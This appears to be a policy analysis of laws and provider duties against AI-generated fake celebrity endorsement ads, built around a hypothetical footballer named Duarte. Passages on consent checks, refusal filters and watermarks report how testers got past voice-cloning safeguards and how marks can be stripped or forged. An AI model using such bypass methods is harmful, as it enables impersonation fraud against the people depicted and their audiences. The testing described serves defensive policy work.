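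### Can a label duty stop someone who intends to deceive?

The case for labels as a defence against fraud depends on four premises:

1. The ad will carry a label or a hidden mark.
2. The label or mark will still be there when the ad reaches the platform.
3. The platform will look for it, or the viewer will notice it.
4. Whoever finds it will then treat the ad as suspicious.

A labeling rule won't work if it relies on the fraudster to label his own videos. He already risks prison for stealing people's savings, so a $5,000 penalty for a missing label adds almost no deterrent. Labeling is more plausible if the video company adds the mark automatically, since that doesn't require his cooperation. But he can choose a generator whose maker ignores the law, or run an open model on his own computer and remove the marking step.

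Even if the company marks the clip, the mark has to survive editing. The Duarte fraudster combines the video with the cloned voice, adds a logo and exports a new file. The marks that best survive these changes would make the second premise reasonable for fraudsters who don't know how to remove them.

The third premise depends on the platform, because Article 50 does not require it to search ads for marks. Meta already looks for metadata and watermarks, but it found neither in the Ronaldo Nazário video. The EU could treat reading such marks as a reasonable measure under the Digital Services Act, in which case the two laws might do more together than the AI Act does alone.

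The fourth premise is the weakest, because honest sponsors' ads will carry labels too. Some viewers may also trust an unlabelled fake more, because they assume that any AI-made ad would be labelled.

Hidden marks could still help platforms enforce labelling rules like TikTok's by exposing AI-made ads that carry no visible label. That would catch careless fraudsters, but it would also delay ads from some sponsors who forgot to add the label.

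### What the rules require in the Duarte example

Duarte has no duty under any of these rules, because she did not make or approve the ad. The table assumes that both Americans and Europeans see the ad.

| Rule | Fraudster | Agency that rented him the account | Video and voice companies | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement Guides | Must not present a false endorsement | Must not help to create or spread one it knows or should know is deceptive | Uncertain, since the Guides don't name toolmakers | No specific duty just for running the ad |
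| Fake testimonials | Must not create or spread the ad | Probably nothing, unless it helped to make the ad | Must not create or sell fake testimonials, if the rule covers toolmakers | Probably nothing for running it |
| Impersonation | Nothing, unless the ad implies a business's or government's backing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing yet |
| Means and instrumentalities | Liable directly for the deception | Must stop supplying the account once it has reason to know of the fraud | Must stop serving him once they have reason to know | The same in principle, but Section 230 may protect it |
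| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Must disclose that the ad is a deepfake | Nothing, unless it made the ad | Must mark their output | Must mark output only from its own generator |
| New York's law | Probably nothing, because viewers recognise Duarte | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The bank with a genuine contract would do the most to comply. It would have to check that Duarte really uses its account, keep her script truthful and label the video in Europe. The fraudster would ignore every duty in his column. The two AI companies' only unconditional duty is to mark their output, and they could do that without learning what he was selling.

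## New laws on digital copies of a person

Since 2024, lawmakers have begun to regulate AI-made copies of people directly, instead of leaving courts to extend the right of publicity to them. The new laws protect everyone, famous or not, and some also make companies liable for supplying copying tools or hosting the copies. Tennessee's law is in force, but the most ambitious, the federal NO FAKES Act, is still a bill.

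### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), known as the ELVIS Act, took effect on 1 July 2024. It rewrote a 1984 law and gives every individual a property right in the use of their name, photograph, voice and likeness. The law covers a simulated voice if people can readily tell whose it is, so the man behind the Duarte ad could not defend himself by arguing that a computer generated the voice.

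The old law covered advertising, merchandise and fundraising, and an advertiser who knowingly uses Duarte's identity without her consent is still liable. The new law also covers anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public knowing that the person did not authorise it, even if nothing is for sale. Right of Publicity Roadmap, a reference site on these laws, calls this a significant expansion that only the First Amendment appears to limit.

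The ELVIS Act also makes a company liable for supplying software or other technology whose "primary purpose or function" is "the production of a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice, or likeness". The company must also know that the individual did not authorise anyone to make that likeness available. The law firm WSGR notes that it is unclear how courts will read "primary purpose or function".

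Before 2024, the owner of a newspaper or television station was liable for an unlawful ad only if it knew that the person had not agreed. Now the owner is also liable if it "reasonably should have known". If a court treated Facebook like a newspaper or television station, Duarte could argue that Meta's suspicions about the advertiser should have made it ask about her consent. That argument would be much weaker in California, and Section 230 could still block her claim in the Ninth Circuit.

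The exceptions in Tennessee's law cover news, satire, biography and fleeting uses, but only as far as the First Amendment protects them. A comedian who relies on the satire exception therefore still has to show that the First Amendment protects the use.

### What the NO FAKES Act would protect

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (S. 4591, 2026) defines what it regulates more exactly than Tennessee's law does. A "digital replica" is a newly created, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as someone's voice or face. It either shows the person in something they never did or materially changes the character of something they did.

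| Ad | Is it a digital replica? |
|---|---|
| Generated video of Duarte praising the app | Yes |
| Real interview with a new script in her cloned voice | Yes, because it changes what she said |
| Real interview with a false caption | No |
| Film of a human double | No |
| Robot dressed as Duarte | No, though *White v. Samsung* might give her a claim in California |
| The bank's licensed video | Yes, but she authorised it |

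A false endorsement claim depends on whether viewers are confused about who approves a product, but this definition does not. Everyone, living or dead, would hold the right, so the regional doctor would not have to show that her endorsement had a market price. The right would last ten years after death, or up to 70 if heirs renewed it and kept using the likeness publicly.

A generator may also match a real person's face by accident. The bill excuses a purely coincidental resemblance only if the real person is not publicly known or their likeness has no commercial value. Duarte meets neither condition, so the bill would not excuse someone who published a generated footballer readily identifiable as her, even if the resemblance was a coincidence.

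Duarte could license the right but not sell it during her lifetime. A licence would normally have to be in writing, be signed by her, last no more than ten years and describe the intended uses with reasonable precision. The description would help with the sponsor who has her permission for a savings account ad but generates one in which she praises a loan. It would not help a platform's reviewers, because the bill's public directory would cover dead people's rights but not living people's licences.

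### Who would be liable

The bill covers supplying an unlawful tool and making an unauthorised digital replica available to the public, which the fraudster does by running his ad. Donaldson (2026), in an alert for the law firm Holland & Knight, describes liability for those who "produce or distribute" a replica, but the bill does not cover producing one. A video company that gives a clip to a single customer could plausibly argue that it made nothing available to the public.

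A product or service is an unlawful tool if it meets any one of three tests:

1. Its main design purpose is to make digital replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals" without authorisation.
2. It has only limited commercially significant uses apart from that.
3. The supplier promotes it for that purpose, or knowingly works with someone who does.

These tests closely follow those in the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), which bans tools for breaking copy protection. But the DMCA ban also covers a "component, or part" of a product, and the bill does not. If a video generator offered a menu of footballers as one feature among fifty, it might pass the first two tests because most of the product is lawful. It could still fail the third if the company promoted the menu.

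Merely supplying a product that meets none of the tests does not make the supplier directly or secondarily liable for replicas that customers publish. This safe harbour has no clear exception for a supplier that learns a particular customer is committing fraud. The bill, unlike trademark law, would probably let the video company keep serving the fraudster after Duarte's agent had sent it proof, although her older claims would remain.

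Platforms would lose much more protection than toolmakers. The bill classifies the new right as intellectual property for the purposes of Section 230, which would settle the disagreement between the Ninth and Third Circuits for this right. Duarte could then sue Meta in California over an ad that Meta had merely run, but only if Meta had received a valid notice or a court order about the ad, or had wilfully avoided receiving one. The bill also states that platforms have no general duty to look for replicas, so Meta could keep approving ads with replicas of Duarte until she complained.

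### After a notice

Duarte's notice would have to identify her and the ad, give enough information to find it, and state her good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and that no exception applies. To keep its safe harbour, the platform must then remove the ad "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible" and tell both her and the advertiser. Taiwan's rule gives platforms 24 hours.

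A social media platform must also block later uploads that match the removed ad's digital fingerprint, an identifier computed from the file. The bill requires a fingerprint that is almost certain to differ between different files. This protects honest uploaders but makes the duty easy to evade, since a small edit may produce a file that no longer matches. The scammers in *Bouck* allegedly ran at least 86 versions of their ads, and each could have needed its own notice.

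The fingerprint duty also applies only to copies uploaded after the platform has processed the notice. The Medicare ad that the Tech Transparency Project found had 59 identical versions. If a fake Duarte ad already had 59 copies running, her agent would have to locate every one.

An even bigger weakness is that an ad running in short bursts, as "chameleon" ads do, may stop before the person it copies can send a notice.

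She could also use the notice to ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify the advertiser. If the paperwork is in order, the clerk must issue it without a judge reviewing the request first. In her case, it might reveal only the agency that rented out the account.

### What she could recover

| Defendant | Minimum for publishing a replica | Minimum for an unlawful tool |
|---|---|---|
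| Individual | $5,000 per work | $5,000 per product |
| Online service that tried in good faith to meet its duties | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |
| Online service that did not | $5,000 per display or copy, up to $750,000 per work | $750,000 per product |
| Other company | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |

The plaintiff gets either the minimum or her actual losses plus the defendant's profits from the use, whichever is higher. The minimum may not matter to a star whose campaign would have cost €200,000, but it matters a great deal to the regional doctor, because California's equivalent is $750. She would also risk less by suing, since a losing plaintiff pays the other side's legal fees only if she sued in bad faith.

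A platform that ignored its duties would reach the $750,000 limit for one work after 150 displays. If the 86 versions in *Bouck* counted as separate works and all showed the same person, she could claim up to $64.5 million from that platform, or up to $2.15 million from one that had tried to comply. This difference gives platforms a strong reason to build a working notice system, but much less reason to improve ad review, because liability starts only with a notice.

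The man who lost his savings to the ad would have no claim under the bill, which would give the right to sue only to the person depicted, a parent or guardian if that person is a child, and the record company if that person is a recording artist.

### The case for the bill

MusicRow's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act Toward Passage* (2026) sets out the supporters' main arguments, which are that the bill would protect every American and not only celebrities, preserve news reporting and parody, and reduce litigation by creating one national rule. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, from Senator Blackburn's office, quotes the Democratic sponsor, Chris Coons, saying that everyone deserves the right "no matter if you’re Taylor Swift or an 8th grader in Wilmington". *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act*, from the RIAA, the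 recording industry's trade association, adds that the bill would still let American AI companies compete globally.

The bill's text supports the claim about everyone, and its general safe harbour for toolmakers supports the RIAA's claim. The claim about a single national rule is much weaker. The bill overrides state-law claims only where the replica appears in "an expressive work", which may not include an ordinary ad. It also preserves state-law claims that existed on 2 January 2025 over digital replicas, including those under the ELVIS Act, as well as state laws on sexually explicit and election-related replicas. Duarte could therefore still sue over the same ad under federal law and the laws of several states.

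Marsha Blackburn, the Republican sponsor, also presented the bill as a way to fight online scams. It would let Duarte get an ad removed faster than she could through a lawsuit, but it would do little for people who see the ad before she does.

### The free-speech objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, opposed the 2025 version. It argued that the bill would make platforms remove speech whenever someone complained, filter out later copies, and unmask anonymous users on little more than the complainant's word. It also objected to the liability for tools, arguing that the limits on it would not reassure developers because a bare allegation would be enough to target them.

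The 2026 version of the NO FAKES Act added a counter-notice, which lets an uploader dispute a removal, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office. The bill still includes the notices, filters, subpoenas and tool liability.

If a comedian generates a video of a prime minister praising toilet cleaner, he should win in court, because the bill exempts genuine satire and parody. But if the prime minister's office sends a notice, the platform's safe choice is to remove the clip. Even if its lawyers are 90% sure that the clip is parody, leaving it up carries a one-in-ten chance of owing at least $25,000. That averages at least $2,500 before legal costs, while the clip may earn the platform $20. The bill limits a platform's damages if it reasonably believed that something was not a digital replica, but not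 if it reasonably believed that a replica was parody.

The comedian can send a counter-notice, but he has to sign it by hand in front of a notary, give his contact details and agree to accept a lawsuit. The Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), from the adult entertainment industry's trade association, notes that copyright disputes under the DMCA need only an electronic signature. The platform may then restore the clip, but no sooner than 14 days later, when the joke may no longer be topical. The prime minister's office would owe at least $25,000 if it had not considered the parody exception in good faith, which is a serious deterrent if the comedian can afford to sue.

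A real cleaning company that used the same clip to sell toilet cleaner would have a weaker defence. The bill's advertising exception covers ads for exempt works, such as a trailer for the comedian's show, so the company would have to rely on the general parody exception. Samsung's similar defence failed in *White* because its joke mainly served to sell video recorders.

News reports are better protected. If a broadcaster shows ten seconds of the Duarte ad to warn viewers, the exception plainly applies because the fake is the subject of the report. A longer report also should not match the ad's fingerprint. If a politician falsely claims that genuine footage of him is a deepfake, the platform can rely on its reasonable belief that the footage is real, and it would owe at most actual damages.

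The EFF's objection about tools is weak for a large general-purpose generator, which the safe harbour protects, but stronger for a small developer who sells through an app store. If the store has joined the notice system and receives a notice that an app is an unlawful tool, it has to remove the app to keep its own protection. The developer would then need the notary and the 14 days, even if a court would have cleared the app.

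### Where the bill stands

Congress has considered versions of the bill since a discussion draft in 2023. *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), from the law firm Manatt, counts the version introduced on 20 May 2026 as the bill's fourth appearance and says new supporters in media and technology may give it its best chance yet. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously by voice vote on 18 June. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026) reports that Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt still raised First Amendment concerns, and that Democrat Alex Padilla commented on the duties the bill places on platforms.

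On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips a formal vote but fails if any senator objects. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting, Cruz objected "at least as of now" but said he was happy to work with Blackburn. He asked whether the bill might outlaw satire from sites like The Onion, or the AI-made images that President Trump shares. Coons replied that no other AI bill was as ready to pass.

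The bill's exceptions explicitly include satire, so Cruz's example is not a gap in the definition. But the parody case suggests that he has a point about what platforms would do after a notice. An easy amendment would extend the reasonable-belief protection to the exceptions.

The Senate can still hold an ordinary vote on the bill despite the objection. If the bill has not passed both houses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

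### Denmark and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

In 2025 Denmark's government proposed adding protection against deepfakes to copyright law. The draft would ban publishing realistic digital imitations of someone's face, body or voice without consent, with exceptions for parody and satire. Protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. Duarte could use the law to demand that the ad be removed, but because it covers publishing, it would not naturally apply to the companies whose software made the copy. The government planned for the law to take effect on 31 March 2026, and anyone relying on it should check whether parliament adopted it, and in what form.

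The United States has one recent federal statute on AI copies, which Cruz wrote and Trump signed in May 2025. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*, it makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-made ones, without consent, and requires social media and similar sites to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's notice. It would not help Duarte, who is fully dressed in the ad. It could help some people whose photos were turned into nudes by nudifying apps, but it punishes those who publish the pictures rather than the companies that supply the apps.

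### Would the tests reach the tools used on Duarte?

Tennessee's test and the bill's tests both work best against tools that someone has built around one person.

| Tool | ELVIS Act | NO FAKES Act |
|---|---|---|
| Add-on that teaches an open model to draw Duarte | Yes, if the supplier knows she did not agree | Yes, on the same condition |
| App sold as an "Ana Duarte voice generator" without her permission | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
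| General generator that produces Duarte when a customer types her name | Probably not | Probably not, unless the company promotes this |
| General video generator given photographs of her | No | No |
| Service that clones any voice a customer uploads | Unsettled | Probably not |

The fraudster used the last two. Customers of a general video generator make product demonstrations, cartoons and birthday greetings, and few of their clips depend on copying a real person. The generator clearly passes both tests, even though it made the face that persuaded Duarte's supporter.

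The voice-cloning service is a closer case, because copying voices is all it does. Whether Tennessee's law covers it depends on what "a particular, identifiable individual" means. If the phrase means one person around whom the tool is built, the law doesn't cover a service that clones any recording. If it means any identifiable person, almost every clone counts, and making them is the service's primary function.

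The narrow reading gives "particular" a meaning of its own, since "identifiable" alone would already exclude anonymous voices. The broad reading fits the aim of the law better, because a service that can copy anyone is more dangerous than one that can copy only Duarte. Even on the broad reading, the service would have to know that she had not agreed. It probably did not know this when the fraudster uploaded a minute of interview and a script. It would know after receiving a letter from her agent, and supplying her voice again could then make it liable.

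The bill is harder to apply to the service, because unauthorised copying has to be the purpose of the product. Suppose the service makes 10,000 clones a month, of which 7,000 are of customers' own voices, 2,000 are of people who agreed and 1,000 are of people who did not. It would easily pass the first two tests. If 9,000 were unauthorised, Duarte could argue that the lawful uses were commercially insignificant, but the service could answer that the bill requires "specifically identified" people and that its customers chose whom to copy. If a court accepted that answer, the safe harbour would protect the service from her claim under the new right, even though it supplied the voice in the ad.

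## Which duties a generative AI provider could carry out

Tests based on a product's main purpose will rarely catch the tools used on Duarte, because most of those tools' customers are honest. Lawmakers could instead require particular steps from any generative AI provider, whatever its product is for. Such a duty is workable if it passes four tests:

1. Knowledge: the provider can know the fact that the duty depends on.
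2. Reach: the duty covers the tools that fraudsters use.
3. Lawful use: sponsors, satirists and other honest customers can carry on.
4. Checking: an outsider can find out whether the provider complies.

Providers could not tell whether they were complying with a duty not to help make fraudulent ads, because neither the video company nor the voice company sees the finished ad. They could tell whether they were complying with a ban on generating realistic faces, but the ban would also prevent lawful uses. Five narrower duties would work better than either.

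| Duty | Fact it depends on | Can the provider know it? |
|---|---|---|
| Get proof of consent before cloning a voice or face | Whether the person agreed to the cloning | Yes, if the person takes part |
| Refuse realistic likenesses of public figures | Whether the output shows one | Usually, for people on a list |
| Mark output as AI-made | Whether its own system made the file | Always |
| Identify customers and keep logs | Who made which file | Yes, if customers give true details |
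| Block a likeness after notice | Whether the person has objected | Yes, once the notice arrives |

### Proof of consent

A voice-cloning service can choose a new sentence, ask the speaker to read it aloud, and compare that recording with the sample the customer uploaded. The fraudster has a minute of Duarte discussing a football match, but no recording of her reading that sentence.

Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six voice-cloning products for a study published in March 2025. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Brookman's (2025) testimony to a US Senate committee, describes how the organisation's researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available recordings and easily succeeded with four products. NBC Miami reports that they also got past a fifth, Resemble AI, by playing a recording from a computer.

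| Product | Check on the speaker's consent | Details needed for an account |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Customer ticks a box | More than a name and email |
| Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | Customer ticks a box | Name, email or both |
| Resemble AI | Live recording, which researchers got past | More than a name and email |
| Descript | Recorded consent statement, somewhat effective | Name, email or both |

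Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the sample was small and that not every company answered the researchers' questions. The products may also have changed since the test. But the test shows that a product with a better check was already on the market. The main way to get around Descript's check was to clone the voice with another service and have the clone read the statement. A fraudster who already has such a clone has little need for Descript, so the check mainly pushes fraudsters to services with weaker checks.

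Sora, OpenAI's video app, applied a similar idea to faces. New users recorded themselves speaking, filmed themselves from several angles, and then chose whether other people could put them in videos (Michigan Public, 2025). Some Chinese platforms that license people's faces for AI dramas and ads also record what the person has agreed to. *Rent your face for AI dramas?* (Li, 2026) describes applicants who upload photographs, verify their identity and sign an agreement on how customers may use their likeness, sometimes for about 100 yuan ($15) a video. An agreement like that could show that Duarte had approved an ad for a savings account but not one for a loan, whereas a spoken sentence proves only that she allowed the cloning.

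For voices, the duty is a small burden on honest customers, since a sponsor or dubbing studio can usually ask the speaker to read a sentence. But it excludes the comedian who wants to clone the prime minister's voice, because the prime minister won't read one for him. It also excludes a patient who has lost her voice and wants to rebuild it from old recordings, unless the service accepts other proof. The burden is much heavier for video, because people animate family photographs and street scenes, and few would track down everyone in the picture. The duty therefore suits voice cloning and realistic talking portraits better than video generators in general. Compliance is easy to check, because a tester needs only an account, a willing colleague and some public audio.

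### Refusing to copy famous people

A provider can refuse a request when the customer types a famous name or uploads a famous face, and it can withhold a finished picture that shows one. Providers differ widely in how often they do this. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre, asked six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology leaders and other public figures at a protest. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo deepfaked himself*, Grok allowed practically anything, ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half of the figures, and Sora was highly restricted.

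Sora has since closed. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* (2026) gave the closing dates as 26 April for the app and website and 24 September for the version that other software could use. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the people and computing power for other work, so the closure doesn't show that strict controls drive customers away.

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, tightened its controls under pressure. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that six Hollywood studios made demands of the company soon after it released the video model Seedance 2.0 in China, because of a generated clip with the likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt. The studios' trade association sent a cease-and-desist letter in February 2026, Knapp (2026) reports in *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*. ByteDance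 relaunched the model in March with hidden marks and new safeguards, though The Next Web (2026) cited testing that suggested people could still get past them. In August the association said that ByteDance had acted on its feedback, according to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026). Reaching this point took some of the world's best-funded rights holders about six months, and the regional doctor has no such association to act for her.

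Filtering names would not have stopped the Duarte fraudster, because he uploaded photographs. The video company would have had to match faces against a list, and longer lists produce more false matches. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, and that each comparison is independent. With 5,000 public figures on the list, about 0.5% of photographs of ordinary people would match somebody. With 500,000, roughly the size of Meta's list, about 39% would. Meta reduces this problem by matching faces only in ads that already look suspicious, but a video company would have no such reason to suspect a photograph of a woman in a training jacket.

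Requiring a closer match would block fewer ordinary people by mistake, but it would let more near-copies through. In November 2026 the studio of the Chinese actor Peng Yuchang complained about "face blending" after a character in a video closely resembled him. *AI face blending makes it harder to trace unauthorized use, expert warns* (Jiang, 2026) explains that the software turns several faces into lists of numbers, mixes them in chosen proportions and generates a new face from the result. A face that is mostly Duarte's could fall just outside the filter's limit and still convince her supporters.

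The voice company can refuse more selectively because it has the script. Consumer Reports recommends that services block unauthorised clones of celebrities and politicians, and separately that they block phrases common in scams. A service could refuse only when a customer requested both a celebrity's or politician's voice and a script containing such phrases, with an exception for customers who proved consent. This rule would not block the comedian, but it would miss a fraudster whose script avoided those phrases.

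Outsiders can use an ordinary account to test which requests an AI tool refuses, as the Tow Center did, but they can't see which requests from other users it allowed. Audits could help reveal these. In June 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner found that X and xAI, the company behind Grok, had lacked valid consent to use people's personal information to generate sexualised deepfakes. According to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), both companies committed to quarterly reports and annual independent audits, and the commissioner reserved judgement on whether these measures would work.

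### Marks that ad platforms can read

A provider always knows when its own system makes a file, so it could mark the file, and the mark would not stop anyone from using it. However, the mark may not survive until the ad reaches the platform, and the platform may not check for it.

The two main kinds of mark are signed provenance records and watermarks. A signed provenance record, usually in the C2PA or Content Credentials format, accompanies the file and lists its origin and edits. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the picture or sound. The signature on a record stops matching when the file's data change, so re-encoding, resizing, a screenshot or a platform's own upload process can strip or invalidate the record, according to *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026). The Duarte fraudster's ordinary editing would probably destroy the video company's record,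 even if he didn't intend it to.

Watermarks last better. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) lists robustness above 99% under common edits for Google's SynthID-Image, and above 90% for another method, Stable Signature, after 90% of the picture is cropped away. These figures are hard to compare because developers choose the watermark strengths and the rival methods in their own tests. They also concern images rather than edited video ads. A fraudster who knows about the watermark can have another model redraw the clip, and a mark that survives compression may not survive that, according to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026). A forger can also add a watermark to a genuine video, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), which could get an honest sponsor's ad held up.

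The platforms have done badly at reading marks even when nobody was trying to hide them. In October 2025 Indicator published 516 AI-made posts on five platforms, and the platforms labelled 169 of them (33%). Its second audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools in early 2026.

| Platform | Share of AI-made posts labelled in the second audit |
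|---|---|
| LinkedIn, Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Some failures began with the provider. Meta did not appear to attach Content Credentials to files from its own AI site. It used a different metadata field, which Instagram recognised on some images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*. In a separate test, The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with intact Content Credentials to eight platforms, according to its report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database. None kept the credentials, and only YouTube indicated that AI had made the video. All these tests used ordinary posts, and a platform could read a mark during ad review without showing users a label. Still, a platform that fails to label an unaltered file from a major provider is unlikely to do much with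 a damaged one.

General-purpose chatbots do not reliably identify AI-made videos that carry no visible mark. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) showed three chatbots Sora videos with the visible watermark removed. Grok failed to recognise them as AI-made in 95% of prompts, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. ChatGPT's failure is striking because OpenAI also made Sora. Specialised detectors may do better.

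Two laws have recently begun to require AI providers to mark their output. Since 2 August 2026, California has required providers with more than a million monthly users to put a durable hidden mark in AI-made images, video and audio, and to offer the public a free detector. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) adds that a provider must cancel a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled the marks. The EU's marking rule began to apply to older generators on 2 December. According to the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, the chairs of the EU working group on marking describe the two sets of rules as aligned, so one design may satisfy both.

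Compliance is easy to test, and the first results were poor. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined thirteen providers for Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image from its owner's generator. One person can also check a company's claims. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* reports that downloaded Sora videos contained the signed record only when they had no visible watermark, although OpenAI had said that all of them contained it.

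### Customer records and logs

If a hidden mark contains a serial number and the provider records which account made each file, an investigator who finds the Duarte ad can ask the provider who ordered the clip. California requires the hidden mark to identify the file uniquely and to give the system, its version and the date. The mark does not have to identify the customer, so tracing the customer depends on the provider's own records.

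Consumer Reports advises voice services to collect card details along with names and emails, so that they can trace fraudulent audio. Four of the six services it tested asked for less information. Card details can help trace a user, but a fraudster can use a stolen card, just as banned advertisers use other people's identity documents.

A voice-cloning provider may find a customer's usage records more useful than his name for detecting fake endorsements. A customer who makes investment pitches in the voices of forty famous people in a week has almost certainly not signed forty contracts, even though any one of the recordings could have come from a real sponsor. Ad platforms may never notice this, because he can spread the ads across many accounts and several platforms, but the provider has all forty recordings.

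One American case shows that investigators can start from a fake recording and identify the software that made it. Before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, a political consultant and a magician used ElevenLabs to clone Joe Biden's voice for a robocall that discouraged people from voting. Brookman cites the security company Pindrop, which identified the software behind the call, and reports that the consultant faced a $6 million fine and criminal charges. It is unclear whether ElevenLabs' records helped anyone find the consultant, and a fraudster abroad who used a false name would be much harder to charge.

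Logging also poses a privacy risk, because it records what millions of honest people have made, some of it intimate or politically risky. A provider could reduce that risk by storing a digital fingerprint instead of each clip, deleting the fingerprint after a fixed period and releasing names only on a court order. The period can't be too short, because a victim may not discover an investment fraud for months.

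Outsiders can see what a service asks for at sign-up but not whether its logs are complete. An auditor could test the logs by opening an account, making a few files and later asking the company to identify the customer who made them from the files alone.

### Blocking a likeness after notice

Under this duty, a provider would refuse to generate Duarte's likeness after her agent wrote to it, so it wouldn't have to guess whether she objects. OpenAI did something similar in October 2025, when it paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora after his daughter complained. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also invited representatives and estates of other public figures to make similar requests. OpenAI acknowledged free speech interests in depicting historical figures but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control how they are depicted.

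That approach would let a prime minister stop every comedian from generating his likeness. A narrower rule would let politicians block realistic footage that carries no visible AI label, but not obvious satire. Blocking by name also needs care, because a schoolteacher who shares Duarte's name should be able to make a video of herself.

A notice would usually come too late for the ad that prompted it. It could stop the fraudster's next clip, but only at companies that had received the notice. Indicator counted 82 companies that had signed the relevant part of the EU's code of practice on AI content. At half an hour per notice, writing to all of them would take 41 hours. A footballer's agent might manage that, but a doctor probably would not. A shared address for notices would solve this with little effort. Compliance with this duty is the easiest to check, since the agent can try to generate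 a clip of Duarte.

### Would fraudsters simply switch tools?

All five duties apply to companies, and some generators run without one. The main argument against provider duties has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can recall an openly released model once people have copied it to their own computers.
2. If commercial services add checks, fraudsters will switch to open models or laxer services.
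3. Fraudsters can also use genuine footage, which needs no AI.
4. Provider duties will therefore burden honest customers and stop almost no fraud.

A user with their own copy of a model can skip the consent check, the log and the step that adds a mark. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* concludes that no watermark is secure against a determined attacker with full access to the model. Claburn reported in The Register that the Consumer Reports researcher conceded that open-source cloning software complicates matters, though she still wanted companies to do more. From January 2027, California will bar websites that offer AI systems for download or use from knowingly supplying ones that fail its marking rule. That may make such tools harder to find, but it can't affect copies that people already have.

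The second premise is a prediction with much less evidence behind it. According to Brookman, scammers in the vast majority of the cases he described had used commercial tools, many of them free or very cheap. His examples are not a random sample, and most date from a time when fraudsters had little reason to use anything else. When platforms have put obstacles in their way, fraudsters have rented trusted accounts and bought cloaking software. Someone could package an open model for them in the same way. Organised groups would probably switch to open models, while some small operators might give up or make worse fakes.

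The share of fake endorsements that a duty prevents depends on both groups:

share prevented = share made with covered tools × share of those makers who give up

If 80% of fake endorsements came from tools required to check for consent, and 70% of the people making those fakes switched to other tools, the requirement would prevent 24% of all fake endorsements. If 95% switched, it would prevent 4%. Nobody appears to have measured either share. Watermarks would help measure them, because researchers could see whether fakes from one service disappeared after it added a consent check and whether unmarked fakes replaced them.

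The third premise is also true, but it supports a smaller conclusion. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) points out that ordinary editing software was enough for impersonation long before AI. But a genuine interview with a false caption does not show Duarte praising the app. A fraudster who had to rely on real footage would have fewer ads to choose from, and probably less convincing ones.

Marks and logs can be useful even if they don't stop anyone from making a fake. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 AI-made endorsements are licensed and 1,000 are fraudulent, and that marks survive on 90% of the licensed ads and 20% of the fraudulent ones. Of the 1,700 ads with no mark, 800 would be fraudulent, or 47%, compared with 10% of all the ads. A missing mark would then be a good reason to look more closely. If ordinary editing removed the marks from half the licensed ads, only 15% of the unmarked ads would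 be fraudulent. The platform would also need some other way to tell that an unmarked ad was made with AI. The benefit depends on editing programs and platforms preserving marks as well as on providers adding them.

A fraudster who learned that platforms distrusted unmarked ads might leave the mark on. His ad would attract less suspicion, but the provider could then use its log to trace the ad to his account.

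### What the platform can see

The platform is in a much better position than either AI company to recognise the fraud as a whole.

| Fact | Video company | Voice company | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duarte's face | Yes | No | Yes |
| The words in her voice | No | Yes | Yes |
| The app's logo and landing page | No | No | Yes, though cloaking can hide the real page |
| Who is paying | The clip's buyer | The recording's buyer | The ad account's holder, perhaps an agency |
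| The photographs or recording he copied | Yes | Yes | No |
| That AI made it | Yes | Yes | Only if a mark survives or a detector works |
| Whether Duarte agreed | Only by asking | Only by asking | Only by asking |

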